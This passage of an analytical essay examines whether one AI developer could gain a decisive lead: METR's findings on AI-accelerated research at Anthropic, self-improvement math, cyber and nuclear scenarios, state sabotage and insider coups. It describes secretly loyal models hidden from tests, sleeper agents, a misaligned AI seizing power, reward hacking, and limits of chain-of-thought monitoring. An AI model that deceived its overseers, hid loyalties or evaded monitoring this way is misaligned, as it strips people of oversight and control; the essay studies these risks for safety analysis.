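| a leading laboratory's whole stock | about 4 years at fourfold growth a year | about 8 years |

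The compute overhang therefore allows a sudden rise only if the new method needs little compute to reach human level, as Byrnes expects. If it needs all of a large laboratory's compute to get that far, further improvement would have to come from better algorithms, which take research to find.

Another commenter suggests a different bottleneck, which is that the brain might use something like 20 separate innovations, each hard to discover. The commenter argues that because evolution works in small steps, each innovation must have been useful when it appeared, so AI with only some of them should be useful too. Byrnes answers that a partial version would do nothing that LLMs can't already do, so nobody would be impressed until it was nearly complete. A third commenter compares this to the steam engine, which engineers developed through cruder machines that all worked, while somebody who copies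 a modern one part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place.

Byrnes has the stronger argument if developers only watch for impressive results. He measures time from when a new system does something that LLMs can't, and LLMs have improved so much since he wrote that a new method would now have to be very good to reach that point. But researchers who measured the slope of the method's scaling curve at small sizes could recognise its promise long before it outperformed an LLM.

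Greenblatt also expects developers to combine early versions of the new method with LLMs or with imitation. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way, since a person who hears a puzzling remark asks what it means instead of learning to repeat it. If Greenblatt is right, progress would be smoother but would start from the level of the best LLMs. This would favour whichever large laboratory found the idea.

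### How much AI research AI already does

The other route to a fast takeoff is for AI to do AI research, so that each model helps to build the next one sooner. This doesn't require a method that is easy to improve. People call it recursive self-improvement, although the term covers everything from coding assistants to systems that design their successors alone.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training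 compute was not the cause.

METR's broader estimate is that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and that it attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, also with much uncertainty. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

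The estimate depends on which models METR includes. It falls to 1.4 when the data include all developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the rate had not changed, apart from one jump. Anthropic's unreleased models make the acceleration clear. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

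In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and even if they were accurate, the company would not speed up as much as its employees. If 55 percent of the work went 12 times as fast and the rest, such as waiting for experiments, took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only twice as fast. Even if the 55 percent took no time, the work as a whole would go only 2.2 times as fast.

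People still direct AI research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish writes that AI is speeding up the company's work, but that METR found the AI unable to make the most important contributions alone. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, October 2026) concludes that across the industry, AI automates significant parts of research, but no disclosed system sets its own agenda or designs its successors.

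An experiment described in R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* suggests what was missing. Researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, six days, and up to $3,000 each to spend on model use. The papers' authors reviewed both attempts and rejected them, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments without help, but they chose poor directions, kept going after a line of work had failed, and stopped with more than half the money unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which is weaker than the models METR saw. Still, finding a new architecture requires judging which idea deserves a large experiment.

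### Whether the loop would sustain itself

AI can speed up research without setting off an explosion, because later improvements may be harder to find. Researchers often summarise the balance in a number, r, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose hardware is fixed and AI does all the research. Doubling the software's efficiency then doubles the amount of research AI can do in a month, but the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. So the time for each doubling changes by a factor of

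2^(1/r) / 2

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table shows how long ten doublings would take if the first takes three months.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 19 months |
| 1 | 1 | 30 months |
| 0.6 | 1.59 | 43 years |

Even an explosion can take longer than a six-month lead. With r at 1.2, the finder needs 19 months for its thousandfold gain, and a rival that starts six months later has had 13 months to improve by then. But because growth accelerates, the rival has gained only about fortyfold.

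Naam estimates in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?* that, based on current data, the feedback from AI self-improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects superhuman AI in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the work, but no runaway growth "without a major conceptual breakthrough", which is what this scenario assumes. He wrote before METR published its findings, which identified no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. Infobae reports that METR had little confidence in this conclusion after changing its mind several times.

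METR doesn't settle who is right, because a twofold speed-up can come before either a runaway loop or a plateau. The speed-up is also hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic evidently believes it knows something useful about automating research that its rivals don't.

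Byrnes thinks this debate concerns the wrong stage. An AI would become excellent at AI research through a general competence that also made it excellent at everything else. By then the dangerous part of the takeoff would already have happened, and self-improvement would only shorten the rest.

### How one project could out-innovate the world

Hanson objected that a fast takeoff need not be local. In his response to Bostrom's book, he accepted that machines would eventually do almost every mental task better than people, and that they might greatly speed up economic growth. But he could not see how one project with a tiny share of the world's resources could improve its software faster than everybody else combined. Everyone is already trying to innovate as well as they can, and rivals' software can improve itself too.

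A laboratory that does a tenth of the world's AI research has to be more than nine times as productive as the others to outpace them combined, and a team that does a thousandth has to be about a thousand times as productive.

Hanson thinks that intelligence, like industry, needs thousands of inventions made in thousands of places. In his analogy, someone in the year 1000 who knows that industry is coming and that it involves iron and coal might picture a blacksmith forging an industry by himself and demanding that everyone bow to him. In nine years as an AI researcher, Hanson never saw one choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices.

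So far, automated research fits his argument well. Anthropic is not the only developer pursuing it. The newsletter writer therandomarchivist, in *2027*, quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", and reports that OpenAI rated Astra 6.2 as having high self-improvement capabilities. If every leading laboratory doubles its speed, a follower six months behind can cover the same distance in three. If only one does, a lead of six months' progress at the old rate grows to 18 months' within a year. Automation alone therefore produces a runaway leader only if one developer is much better at it than the others, or reaches a self-sustaining loop well before them.

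Hanson's objection is weaker if only a method is missing. The developer who finds it can keep learning from everything other innovators publish, while they have to work without it. That developer needs to add only one idea to a very large body of shared knowledge. The blacksmith comparison also leaves out how much of the necessary industry already exists. A laboratory that found the method would be like a blacksmith who already owned the factories and lacked only the steam engine. But if the new system were good at learning in general and still needed thousands of specific improvements to do useful work, Hanson's objection would hold, and rivals would have time to catch up.

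### Compute, experiments and data

Faster thinking doesn't shorten an experiment whose length is limited by compute. On the earlier estimate, half of OpenAI's compute could complete a 10^26 FLOP run about every day and a half. A hundred such runs, one after another, would take five months even if AI planned each one instantly. A hundred runs at 10^24 FLOP would take less than two days. A takeoff within a six-month lead therefore requires either a method whose advantage is clear in small tests or researchers, human or artificial, who need very few large tests.

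The need for data could also slow a takeoff. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data would delay the process but not stop it from accelerating. The amount of data matters least, because better software achieves the same ability with less compute and data, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments.

Data quality is more of a problem. Developers have improved it largely by drawing on human skill, for instance by paying former investment bankers to build financial models as examples. Once AI is better than the best people, it would have to make better examples itself, by thinking for a long time about each answer or by setting itself tasks that are easier to check than to solve. Forethought expects this to slow every later step by about the same proportion.

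A new architecture would face another delay, which Forethought calls the paradigm tax. LLMs understand the transformer because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it, and none would exist for its replacement. So LLMs that were as good as human researchers at improving transformers might be worse than them at improving the new system. A few papers by the AI that discovered the architecture would not be enough, since LLMs need many varied examples to learn a concept well.

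If the new idea were a way of learning from little data, however, it would remove this delay. A system that learned as efficiently as a person could master its own design from a few papers. Forethought expects automated research to look for such a method. A developer that already had one could avoid the delay while its rivals' LLMs were still slowed by it.

Forethought would be surprised if data bottlenecks more than doubled the length of the explosion. A doubling would matter in a race between two developers, even if it is a minor delay for the world. In the earlier example with r at 1.2, if every step takes twice as long, the rival reaches about 170 instead of 40 by the time the finder reaches 1,000. This cuts the finder's advantage from about 24-fold to 6-fold.

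Forethought takes compute more seriously, because scale-dependent improvements need growing compute and an explosion inside existing data centres would happen too fast for developers to build many new ones. If holding training compute fixed halved the speed of algorithmic progress, r would also halve. An r of 1.2 would become 0.6, and the 19 months in the table would become 43 years. Forethought accepts that this could very plausibly block an explosion. The problem is serious for the automated route, because most of the gain measured in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments came from scale-dependent improvements. It is much less serious for Byrnes's route, in which the new method needs little compute to begin with.

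A system that was superhuman at AI research would still have to learn other work. Forethought thinks the data for this would be quick to collect if people cooperated. A thousand people in one job who recorded their screens and surroundings for four months would provide over 300 years of experience. Companies might refuse, since their private data often protects them from competitors, but an AI developer could offer them shares or promise to use the data only for them. Forethought guesses that AI would learn most of the work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. If the finder had a six-month lead, its rivals could complete their own takeoffs before that year was over.

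## What a developer far ahead of all others could do

A developer that finished its takeoff first would have far better software than anyone else, but it would still have to use that software to gain power over other people. In the extreme case, it would gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that a developer's technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Sotala, 2016, *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*).

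The term covers what the holder could do, whether or not it tries. For four years after 1945, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it did not use them to rule the world. It had few bombs at first and little desire to start another war. A developer with a large lead in AI might also lack the physical means or the will to dominate others.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its opponents in most conflicts but could not stop them from retaliating with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also prevent nuclear retaliation.

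### Economic power

The developer could start by selling its system's work or by using the system to compete with other companies. It would need AI that does valuable work more cheaply than people or rival systems, and enough chips to run many copies. Byrnes's upper bound is that OpenAI's chips could run 14 million AI workers at human speed. Running around the clock, they would match the hours of 59 million full-time employees, less than 2 percent of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers. Hours understate the value of superhuman work, but the developer could not replace most of the economy with the chips it already had.

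The developer would probably earn its first money from software, research and financial trading, which need no factories. It could then buy or rent more chips, but new chip factories take years to build. Physical work would also take longer. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, which could fall below $1 once factories mass-produce them. Robots could help build more robots, but the first factories would depend on suppliers and power companies that still work at human speed.

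A rich company also remains subject to the law. A government can tax it, break it up or seize its data centres, so wealth gives a developer control of a country only if the developer can also influence or overpower the government.

### Cyberattacks

Hacking needs no factories, so it is the quickest way to use a lead. The developer's system would have to find flaws that defenders had missed, write programs to exploit them, and get those programs into the target's machines unnoticed. Thousands of copies could search different software at once. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one overlooked flaw, while defenders have to fix them all. Their example is a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure.

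AI companies are already worried about their current models. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies said organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that days later OpenAI said Astra had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest functions at first.

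An attacker could steal money, secrets and computing power this way, but would find it harder to govern anyone. Once a large attack begins, victims can disconnect machines and repair the flaws. Switching off a country's electricity does not give the attacker command of its police or army. A government could also raid or bomb the attacker's data centres if it knew who was responsible.

### Weapons and nuclear deterrence

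Forethought expects that a single project's AI could do more thinking about military technology in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. Engineers would still have to test the resulting weapons and mass-produce them. A state already has arms factories and test ranges, but a private developer would have to build its own or persuade a government to share.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle, because a country that loses nearly all of them can still do terrible damage with the rest. Suppose it has 200, and an attack on each one succeeds 95 percent of the time. On average, ten survive. To have a 95 percent chance of destroying all 200, the attacker needs a success rate p for each weapon such that

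p^200 = 0.95

which gives a p of about 0.9997. Each attack could fail only about once in 4,000 attempts.

This assumes that the attacks succeed or fail independently. A single cyberattack on the command network might disable many weapons at once or, if it failed, leave all of them usable. Two guests on a podcast hosted by Luisa Rodriguez consider cyberattack the most likely way for AI to undermine deterrence, because bunkers 700 metres underground are safe from AI-guided strikes but the networks that link leaders to weapons are not. They also say that nobody can test a first strike on the real target, so the attacker could rarely be confident that it would work.

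Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might weaken deterrence by making submarines detectable, locating mobile missile launchers, or making missile defence effective. Each would require many sensors or interceptors, which other countries could see being built. Superintelligence might find a way that nobody has thought of, but judging by the methods people can now describe, a lead of a few months would be more likely to bring subnuclear dominance than a strategic monopoly.

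### Political influence

A developer without an army of its own could gain control of one by controlling the people who command it. Its system would have to be much better than human advisers at persuasion and strategy, or at finding gaps in the law. Coups often work by creating the impression that they have already succeeded with broad support. Forethought describes a military in which most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and a few conspirators hack it so that it tells every officer at once that such a coup has taken place.

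Elections and court cases take time, and political opponents could use their own AI to expose a campaign against them. A lead helps most if the developer keeps its best system to itself while everyone else relies on weaker ones. The danger would then be greatest in a country whose officials already depended on the developer's advice.

### Whether a few months would be enough

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that the first project to go through a fast takeoff would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that it could happen in a slower takeoff too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, borrowed the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of D points gives a chance of winning of

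P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A 400-point lead gives a chance of about 91 percent. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest nation was at least 400 points stronger than the whole world had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for instance, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If AI progresses 10 to 100 times as fast as technology did in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 3 years to about 4 months would be equivalent to a 30-year lead then. He estimated at least a 30 percent chance that a single project could gain such an advantage.

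The historical comparison overstates what advanced technology can do on its own. A modern air force sent back 30 years would soon run out of spare parts and suitable fuel. A developer with superhuman designs would have a similar problem if the world's factories could not yet build them.

Kokotajlo found a different mistake. In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that his original argument was wrong because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose rivals find 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 secret ones, which is a three-year lead. If everyone then works ten times as fast, rivals find 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 secrets give a lead of less than four months. A 30-year lead at the old rate would take 3,000 secret ideas, ten times as many as the leader has, and faster progress for everyone does not help it get them.

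The correction is less damaging if one developer has a method that the others lack. The leader Kokotajlo described fell back because most of its progress came from public ideas, which helped everyone equally. A developer whose own method drives most of its progress could add to its secrets faster than its rivals add to theirs. Kokotajlo still thinks that a company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

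Christiano agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining a company that gained control of the American government through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks, not one that went to war with the United States. He thought the company's own AI systems would probably have gained control of the company first.

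Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion by considering the opportunities that a much more capable system would find unused, such as profitable businesses nobody has started, computers nobody has secured, and people nobody has yet tried to manipulate. A superintelligence might find many easy gains where an ordinary person finds none. The first system to exploit some of these opportunities would gain money and computing power that it could use to exploit the rest.

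Christiano suggested that safe AI systems could use up these opportunities first, for instance by repairing insecure software. Byrnes thinks they would not have time, and that even if weaker AI spread around the world for five years, the superintelligence that followed could outbid or outwit it. If AI reached superintelligence in several steps, he expects at least one to be large enough to give the system that took it enormous power.

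His argument is strongest for opportunities that require only thought and an internet connection, though these may become fewer because companies now use LLMs to find weaknesses before attackers do. It is weaker for opportunities that depend on machines and materials, because insight alone can't supply a finished factory. A few months could therefore be enough to do great damage or gain influence over a government, but probably not to build a dominant army from nothing.

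### Sabotage by rival states

Other countries might act before they saw what the developer did with its lead, because they would be in danger if it lost control of its system and it might dominate them if it didn't. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect states to sabotage any project that comes close to a strategic monopoly. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and describe how a state could escalate.

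1. Spies find out what the project is doing and where.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil its training data or weights, so that the finished system performs badly.
3. Hackers openly attack the cooling or power supply of its data centres.
4. The state attacks the data centres with missiles.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The threat is meant to deter each state from seeking dominance, as the threat of retaliation restrains nuclear powers. Burying data centres would make construction take three to five times as long and offer little protection, because hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also considers such a standoff a possible default.

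The theory assumes that rivals can see the project and act in time. That is plausible for a laboratory that spends a year training on hundreds of thousands of chips. If takeoff took 20 weeks, as in the earlier fast example, a foreign government would have only that long to notice it, decide that it was real and attack. In the small-team case, rivals may be unable to see the project at all, because nobody could find ten H100s by satellite. Destroying the chips would not destroy the method if someone had copied the program elsewhere.

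The historical evidence is mixed. States often sabotage rivals' weapons programmes. The Stuxnet computer worm, for example, damaged Iranian machines for enriching uranium, which delayed Iran's programme but did not end it. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Governments may again accept the risk of a stronger rival rather than risk war.

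Deterrence could also make a crisis worse. A state that expected an attack on its data centres might hurry to finish building general AI, and a state that feared a rival's breakthrough might attack because of a false rumour.

### Coups by the developer's own leaders

Sabotage restrains a country that wants to dominate others, but it does little to stop a few people from using a developer's lead to take over their own country. Forethought thinks this could happen even in an established democracy. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some carried out by only a few battalions while the rest of the army stayed out. Coups have been rare in established democracies because soldiers and officials would refuse to take part. AI systems could replace those people and might not refuse.

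If a developer is far ahead, a few executives or officials may have exclusive access to abilities that nobody outside can match. Developers are likely to keep their most dangerous systems from customers and most staff for safety reasons, but a chief executive could demand unmonitored access. Once AI does the research, the developer also needs fewer human researchers, who might otherwise notice misuse and report it.

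Secret loyalty is a way to extend that control to other institutions. In Forethought's account, it could spread as follows.

1. An executive replaces researchers with AI systems that obey him.
2. He tells them to give the next model a hidden loyalty to him and to conceal it from tests.
3. That model helps build its successors and gives them the same loyalty.
4. The company sells the successors to the army and the government, which see only well-behaved systems.
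5. At a chosen moment, the executive tells them to act.

Researchers have already trained "sleeper agent" models that hide their aims until they receive a set signal. Forethought acknowledges that current examples are crude and easy to discover, and that inserting such behaviour unnoticed would be very difficult today. A developer's lead would make it harder to detect, because outside auditors would have weaker AI than the company they were inspecting. If the army could buy competitive systems from several developers, it could use one company's models to check another's.

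The most dramatic version also requires an army that has given fully autonomous weapons a large role. Without such an army, conspirators could try to build their own weapons. Forethought imagines a company with a huge industrial base that faces an attempt to break it up and responds by making thousands of small drones. The factories and robots would take time to build and would be hard to hide, so the government would have a chance to intervene first. A head of state with exclusive access to the best AI could proceed more quietly, by replacing officials with obedient AI systems and finding legal pretexts to remove limits on his power.

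A plot of this kind could also fail if the AI were misaligned, since it might help with the coup and then keep the power for itself.

### Who controls Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic divides formal control between its founders and a trust. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that the seven co-founders own roughly equal stakes, which would give them limited influence after a public offering unless they had special voting rights. According to Fortune's October 2026 article on the company's filing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects most of the board, and a single share held by the founders' joint company carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else.

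No founder can control the company's votes alone, and the trust can replace directors who fail to restrain management. But the company can amend the trust's powers, and voting takes longer than instructing a model. Directors can also act only on what they know. If one executive used an unreleased system for private ends, the trust might not find out for months, if ever.

A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors under a restructuring completed in October 2025, but such a right can give little control in practice. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman. He returned within five days, after nearly all of the staff threatened to leave and the company could not operate without them.

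Employees protected the chief executive on that occasion, but they could also have stopped him from doing something they thought wrong. A laboratory whose AI did most of the research would depend much less on its employees. A board might then find it easier to dismiss an executive the staff supported if the AI systems obeyed the board, but it would be weaker than before if the systems obeyed the executive.

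Restricting what customers can do, as OpenAI did with Astra's cyber abilities, does not close this gap. Having outside evaluators work inside a company, as METR did at Anthropic, helps more. Forethought noted in 2025 that nobody had to disclose publicly what internal models could do. California has since required large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the developers make those assessments themselves.

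### Whether a state would let a company keep its lead

The American government has already interfered with a leading developer. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic publicly launched Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Fable and Mythos models. The government did not publish the order, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that it covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and calls it unprecedented. Anthropic disabled access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026).

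The department lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The company was already in dispute with another part of the government. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) reports that the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" in March.

Anthropic obeyed the order within hours or days and lost 18 days of business with those models, so a state can stop a company from selling what it has built. But the order let Anthropic keep the models and develop better ones. A government worried about foreign rivals might even want the company to keep its lead, as long as officials could supervise it and use the results.

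The government could also take over the project. That would reduce the danger from the company's executives but increase the danger from officials with exclusive access. It would also turn a private lead into a national one, which other countries would have more reason to sabotage. A small team would be even less able than a large company to resist a takeover, but if its method needed only a few chips, the government might not know about the project.

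### The cryptography discoveries of 2026

Late in 2026, two laboratories gained knowledge that could have been very useful to an attacker. Earlier, in July, Anthropic had described new attacks that its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another worked on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing could hardly be better, because the world was already replacing older public-key methods with "post-quantum" ones, designed to withstand quantum computers.

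The later discoveries did concern cryptography in use. In a joint statement on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the methods that protect the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the American government's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies promptly reported them to the government. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries a "significant threat" and urged a faster move to post-quantum methods, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports.

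The NSA had also reportedly asked the laboratories to pause this research. According to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the agency asked that only small, defined teams continue it, in close coordination with the NSA. The article also quotes Ollie Whitehouse, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirming that the discovery was new and valid. The NSA did not immediately respond to questions about the request, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

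The joint statement announced no pause and said that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. But the companies restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models. They also plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

This is good evidence that a lead in AI can produce knowledge with military value before outsiders know it exists. It is weaker evidence that one developer could keep such knowledge to itself, because two developers found weaknesses independently. The companies have withheld the exact dates, so outsiders can't tell how long either was the only one to know of a weakness. They also haven't disclosed how much computing an attack would take, and turning a weakness in the mathematics into a program that reads private messages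 may require much more work.

Both laboratories chose to tell the government, and the NSA could respond because it knew. Their choice is weak evidence of what a developer that wanted power would do. The NSA appears to have relied on a request, rather than an order like the one the Commerce Department had used in June, and the companies seem to have accepted closer consultation without agreeing to stop.

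If OpenAI or Anthropic found the missing method without improving its security, a rival government might get a copy before the company had decided what to do with its lead. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that puts both companies at or slightly below the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. At that level they can resist ordinary criminals but not spies working for a foreign state.

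## Why a sudden new method would make loss of control more likely

A developer could use a large lead as it hoped only if its system followed instructions. A misaligned system, meaning one with aims its developers did not intend, could use the same skills in hacking, persuasion and research to pursue those aims. If it were much more capable than its supervisors, they might be unable to stop or correct it. This could happen with LLMs too, but a sudden new method would increase the risk, because much of what developers know about controlling LLMs might not apply to it and they would have little time to learn more. Competition could leave them even less time, although a developer that was clearly ahead would have less reason to hurry.

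### Safety methods built for language models

Before a developer trains an LLM to behave well, the model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. It can predict what an honest accountant or a patient teacher would say, so the developer doesn't have to build a concept of honesty from scratch. Later training mostly makes the model more likely to imitate some characters and less likely to imitate others. The developer can also describe in ordinary language how the model should behave and use that description in training.

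Chains of thought make supervision easier, because a person or a second model can read them and may notice a plan to cheat before the first model carries it out. This monitoring has always been incomplete, and newer models' reasoning is becoming less readable, but a system that had never learned from text might produce no readable reasoning at all. A planner like the one LeCun proposes would compare possible futures as lists of numbers, and researchers would have to work out what those numbers represent.

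Other precautions don't depend on how a system thinks. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers security for model weights, reviews of proposed code changes, and sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a system can reach. All of these measures could be applied to a new kind of AI, although the developer would have built them to contain weaker systems.

Anthropic also argues in the report that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Much of that argument would not apply to the first system built with a new method. One part relies on experience with earlier Anthropic models, but the new system would have no predecessors. Another part relies on how the company trained the models in question, but nobody would yet know which features of the new system's training to worry about.

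### Why Byrnes expects ruthlessness

Steven Byrnes thinks the problem goes beyond unfamiliarity. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he predicts that a brain-like superintelligence would lie, cheat and steal whenever this served its aims, unless someone first invents a way to prevent it. He uses "brain-like" to describe a reinforcement learning agent that builds a model of the world and uses it to plan.

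He first asks how any system can do something very difficult, such as founding a company and running it for years. Random actions would almost never succeed, so something must explain how the system finds the right ones. He sees only two explanations that work in practice.

The first is imitation, which he considers the source of nearly all of LLMs' ability. Most of the people they imitate are not ruthless, so by default LLMs aren't either.

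The second is what he calls consequentialism. The system has preferences about the future and searches for actions that will satisfy them. The search finds whatever scores best, including actions the programmer would have ruled out had anyone thought of them. People who trained RL agents before LLMs took over the field saw this often. A 2020 DeepMind article that Byrnes cites describes a simulated robot arm meant to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's underside, so it learned to turn the block upside down instead.

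Byrnes expects a far more capable agent to treat human values the same way. If its objective is to make a person happy, it may score very well by forcibly drugging them. If its objective penalises lying, it may learn only to avoid getting caught.

He doesn't think developers could avoid the problem by staying with LLMs, since he expects superintelligence to need more than imitation. Either a new method will supply consequentialism, or developers will modify LLMs until those models depend on it too. He expects a new method, but thinks the result would be ruthless by default either way. If he is right, the good behaviour of current LLMs is very weak evidence about how the first superintelligence will behave.

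In *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, an interview with Byrnes from early 2026, Liron Shapira raised the most natural objection, that coding agents now work on a task for a while, then stop and wait for the next instruction. Shapira shares most of Byrnes's worries, and he had expected such restraint to be much harder to achieve. Byrnes answered that future systems will have different dispositions because they will work differently. When pressed for a number, he reluctantly put the chance of catastrophe at 90 percent.

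### Whether a brain-like system could be kind

Byrnes accepts that most humans are not ruthless, even though they have brain-like intelligence, and much of his research is about why. He attributes this to evolved social instincts, such as wanting to be nice to friends and to impress others. He places these instincts in the brain's reward function, which determines what feels good or bad and is separate from the learning algorithm. A team could therefore copy the learning algorithm and leave out the instincts. The resulting AI would have human abilities without the motives that usually restrain people.

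This is a good answer to anyone who expects kindness to come automatically with intelligence, but it also means that a solution exists and fits in the human genome. Learning and reward may also be less separate than Byrnes supposes. If Marblestone is right that much of the brain's efficiency comes from inborn rewards, a team might have to copy some of the social instincts to get the abilities it wanted. Even a faithful copy would not be obviously safe, since people with ordinary social instincts have run brutal governments even without a superintelligence's advantage over everyone else.

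The missing idea also doesn't have to be brain-like. If it were a better way of storing what an LLM learns after training, most present safety techniques might still work. Byrnes says he is happy for ruthless systems to play chess or design chips. A ruthless chess program harms nobody because it can act only on a chessboard. His argument applies most directly to an agent that makes its own plans and acts freely in the world, which is also the kind of system most likely to give its developer a large lead.

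If a large lab found the method, it would probably start from an LLM. A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests that an LLM might keep human-like goals as RL makes it more consequentialist, because it began by imitating people. Byrnes replies that a system that continues to learn must keep choosing which new ideas to retain. He thinks it would have to judge them by their results, so the influence of human text would fade as it learned more.

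His reply concerns centuries of simulated thought and is less convincing for a system's first few months. Starting from an LLM therefore probably reduces the risk at first. A small team that trained a brain-like agent from scratch would not have that protection.

Simple RL agents provide good evidence for Byrnes's claim that powerful search exploits loopholes, but there is much less evidence on whether a large amount of RL will override what a system learned from people. As RL makes up more of LLM training, the behaviour of LLMs is becoming a better test of his view.

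### Less time to notice a problem

Safety testing has so far had the advantage that each model was only somewhat stronger than the last. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR assessed Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed little risk of catastrophe as of July (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They found Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training less persuasive, and considered its evidence far from good enough to rule out misalignment.

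Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) based its judgement of Claude Opus 4 on the model's limited capabilities and on experience with earlier models. METR (2026) then reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR still accepted the conclusion because evidence gathered after the model's release showed what it couldn't do.

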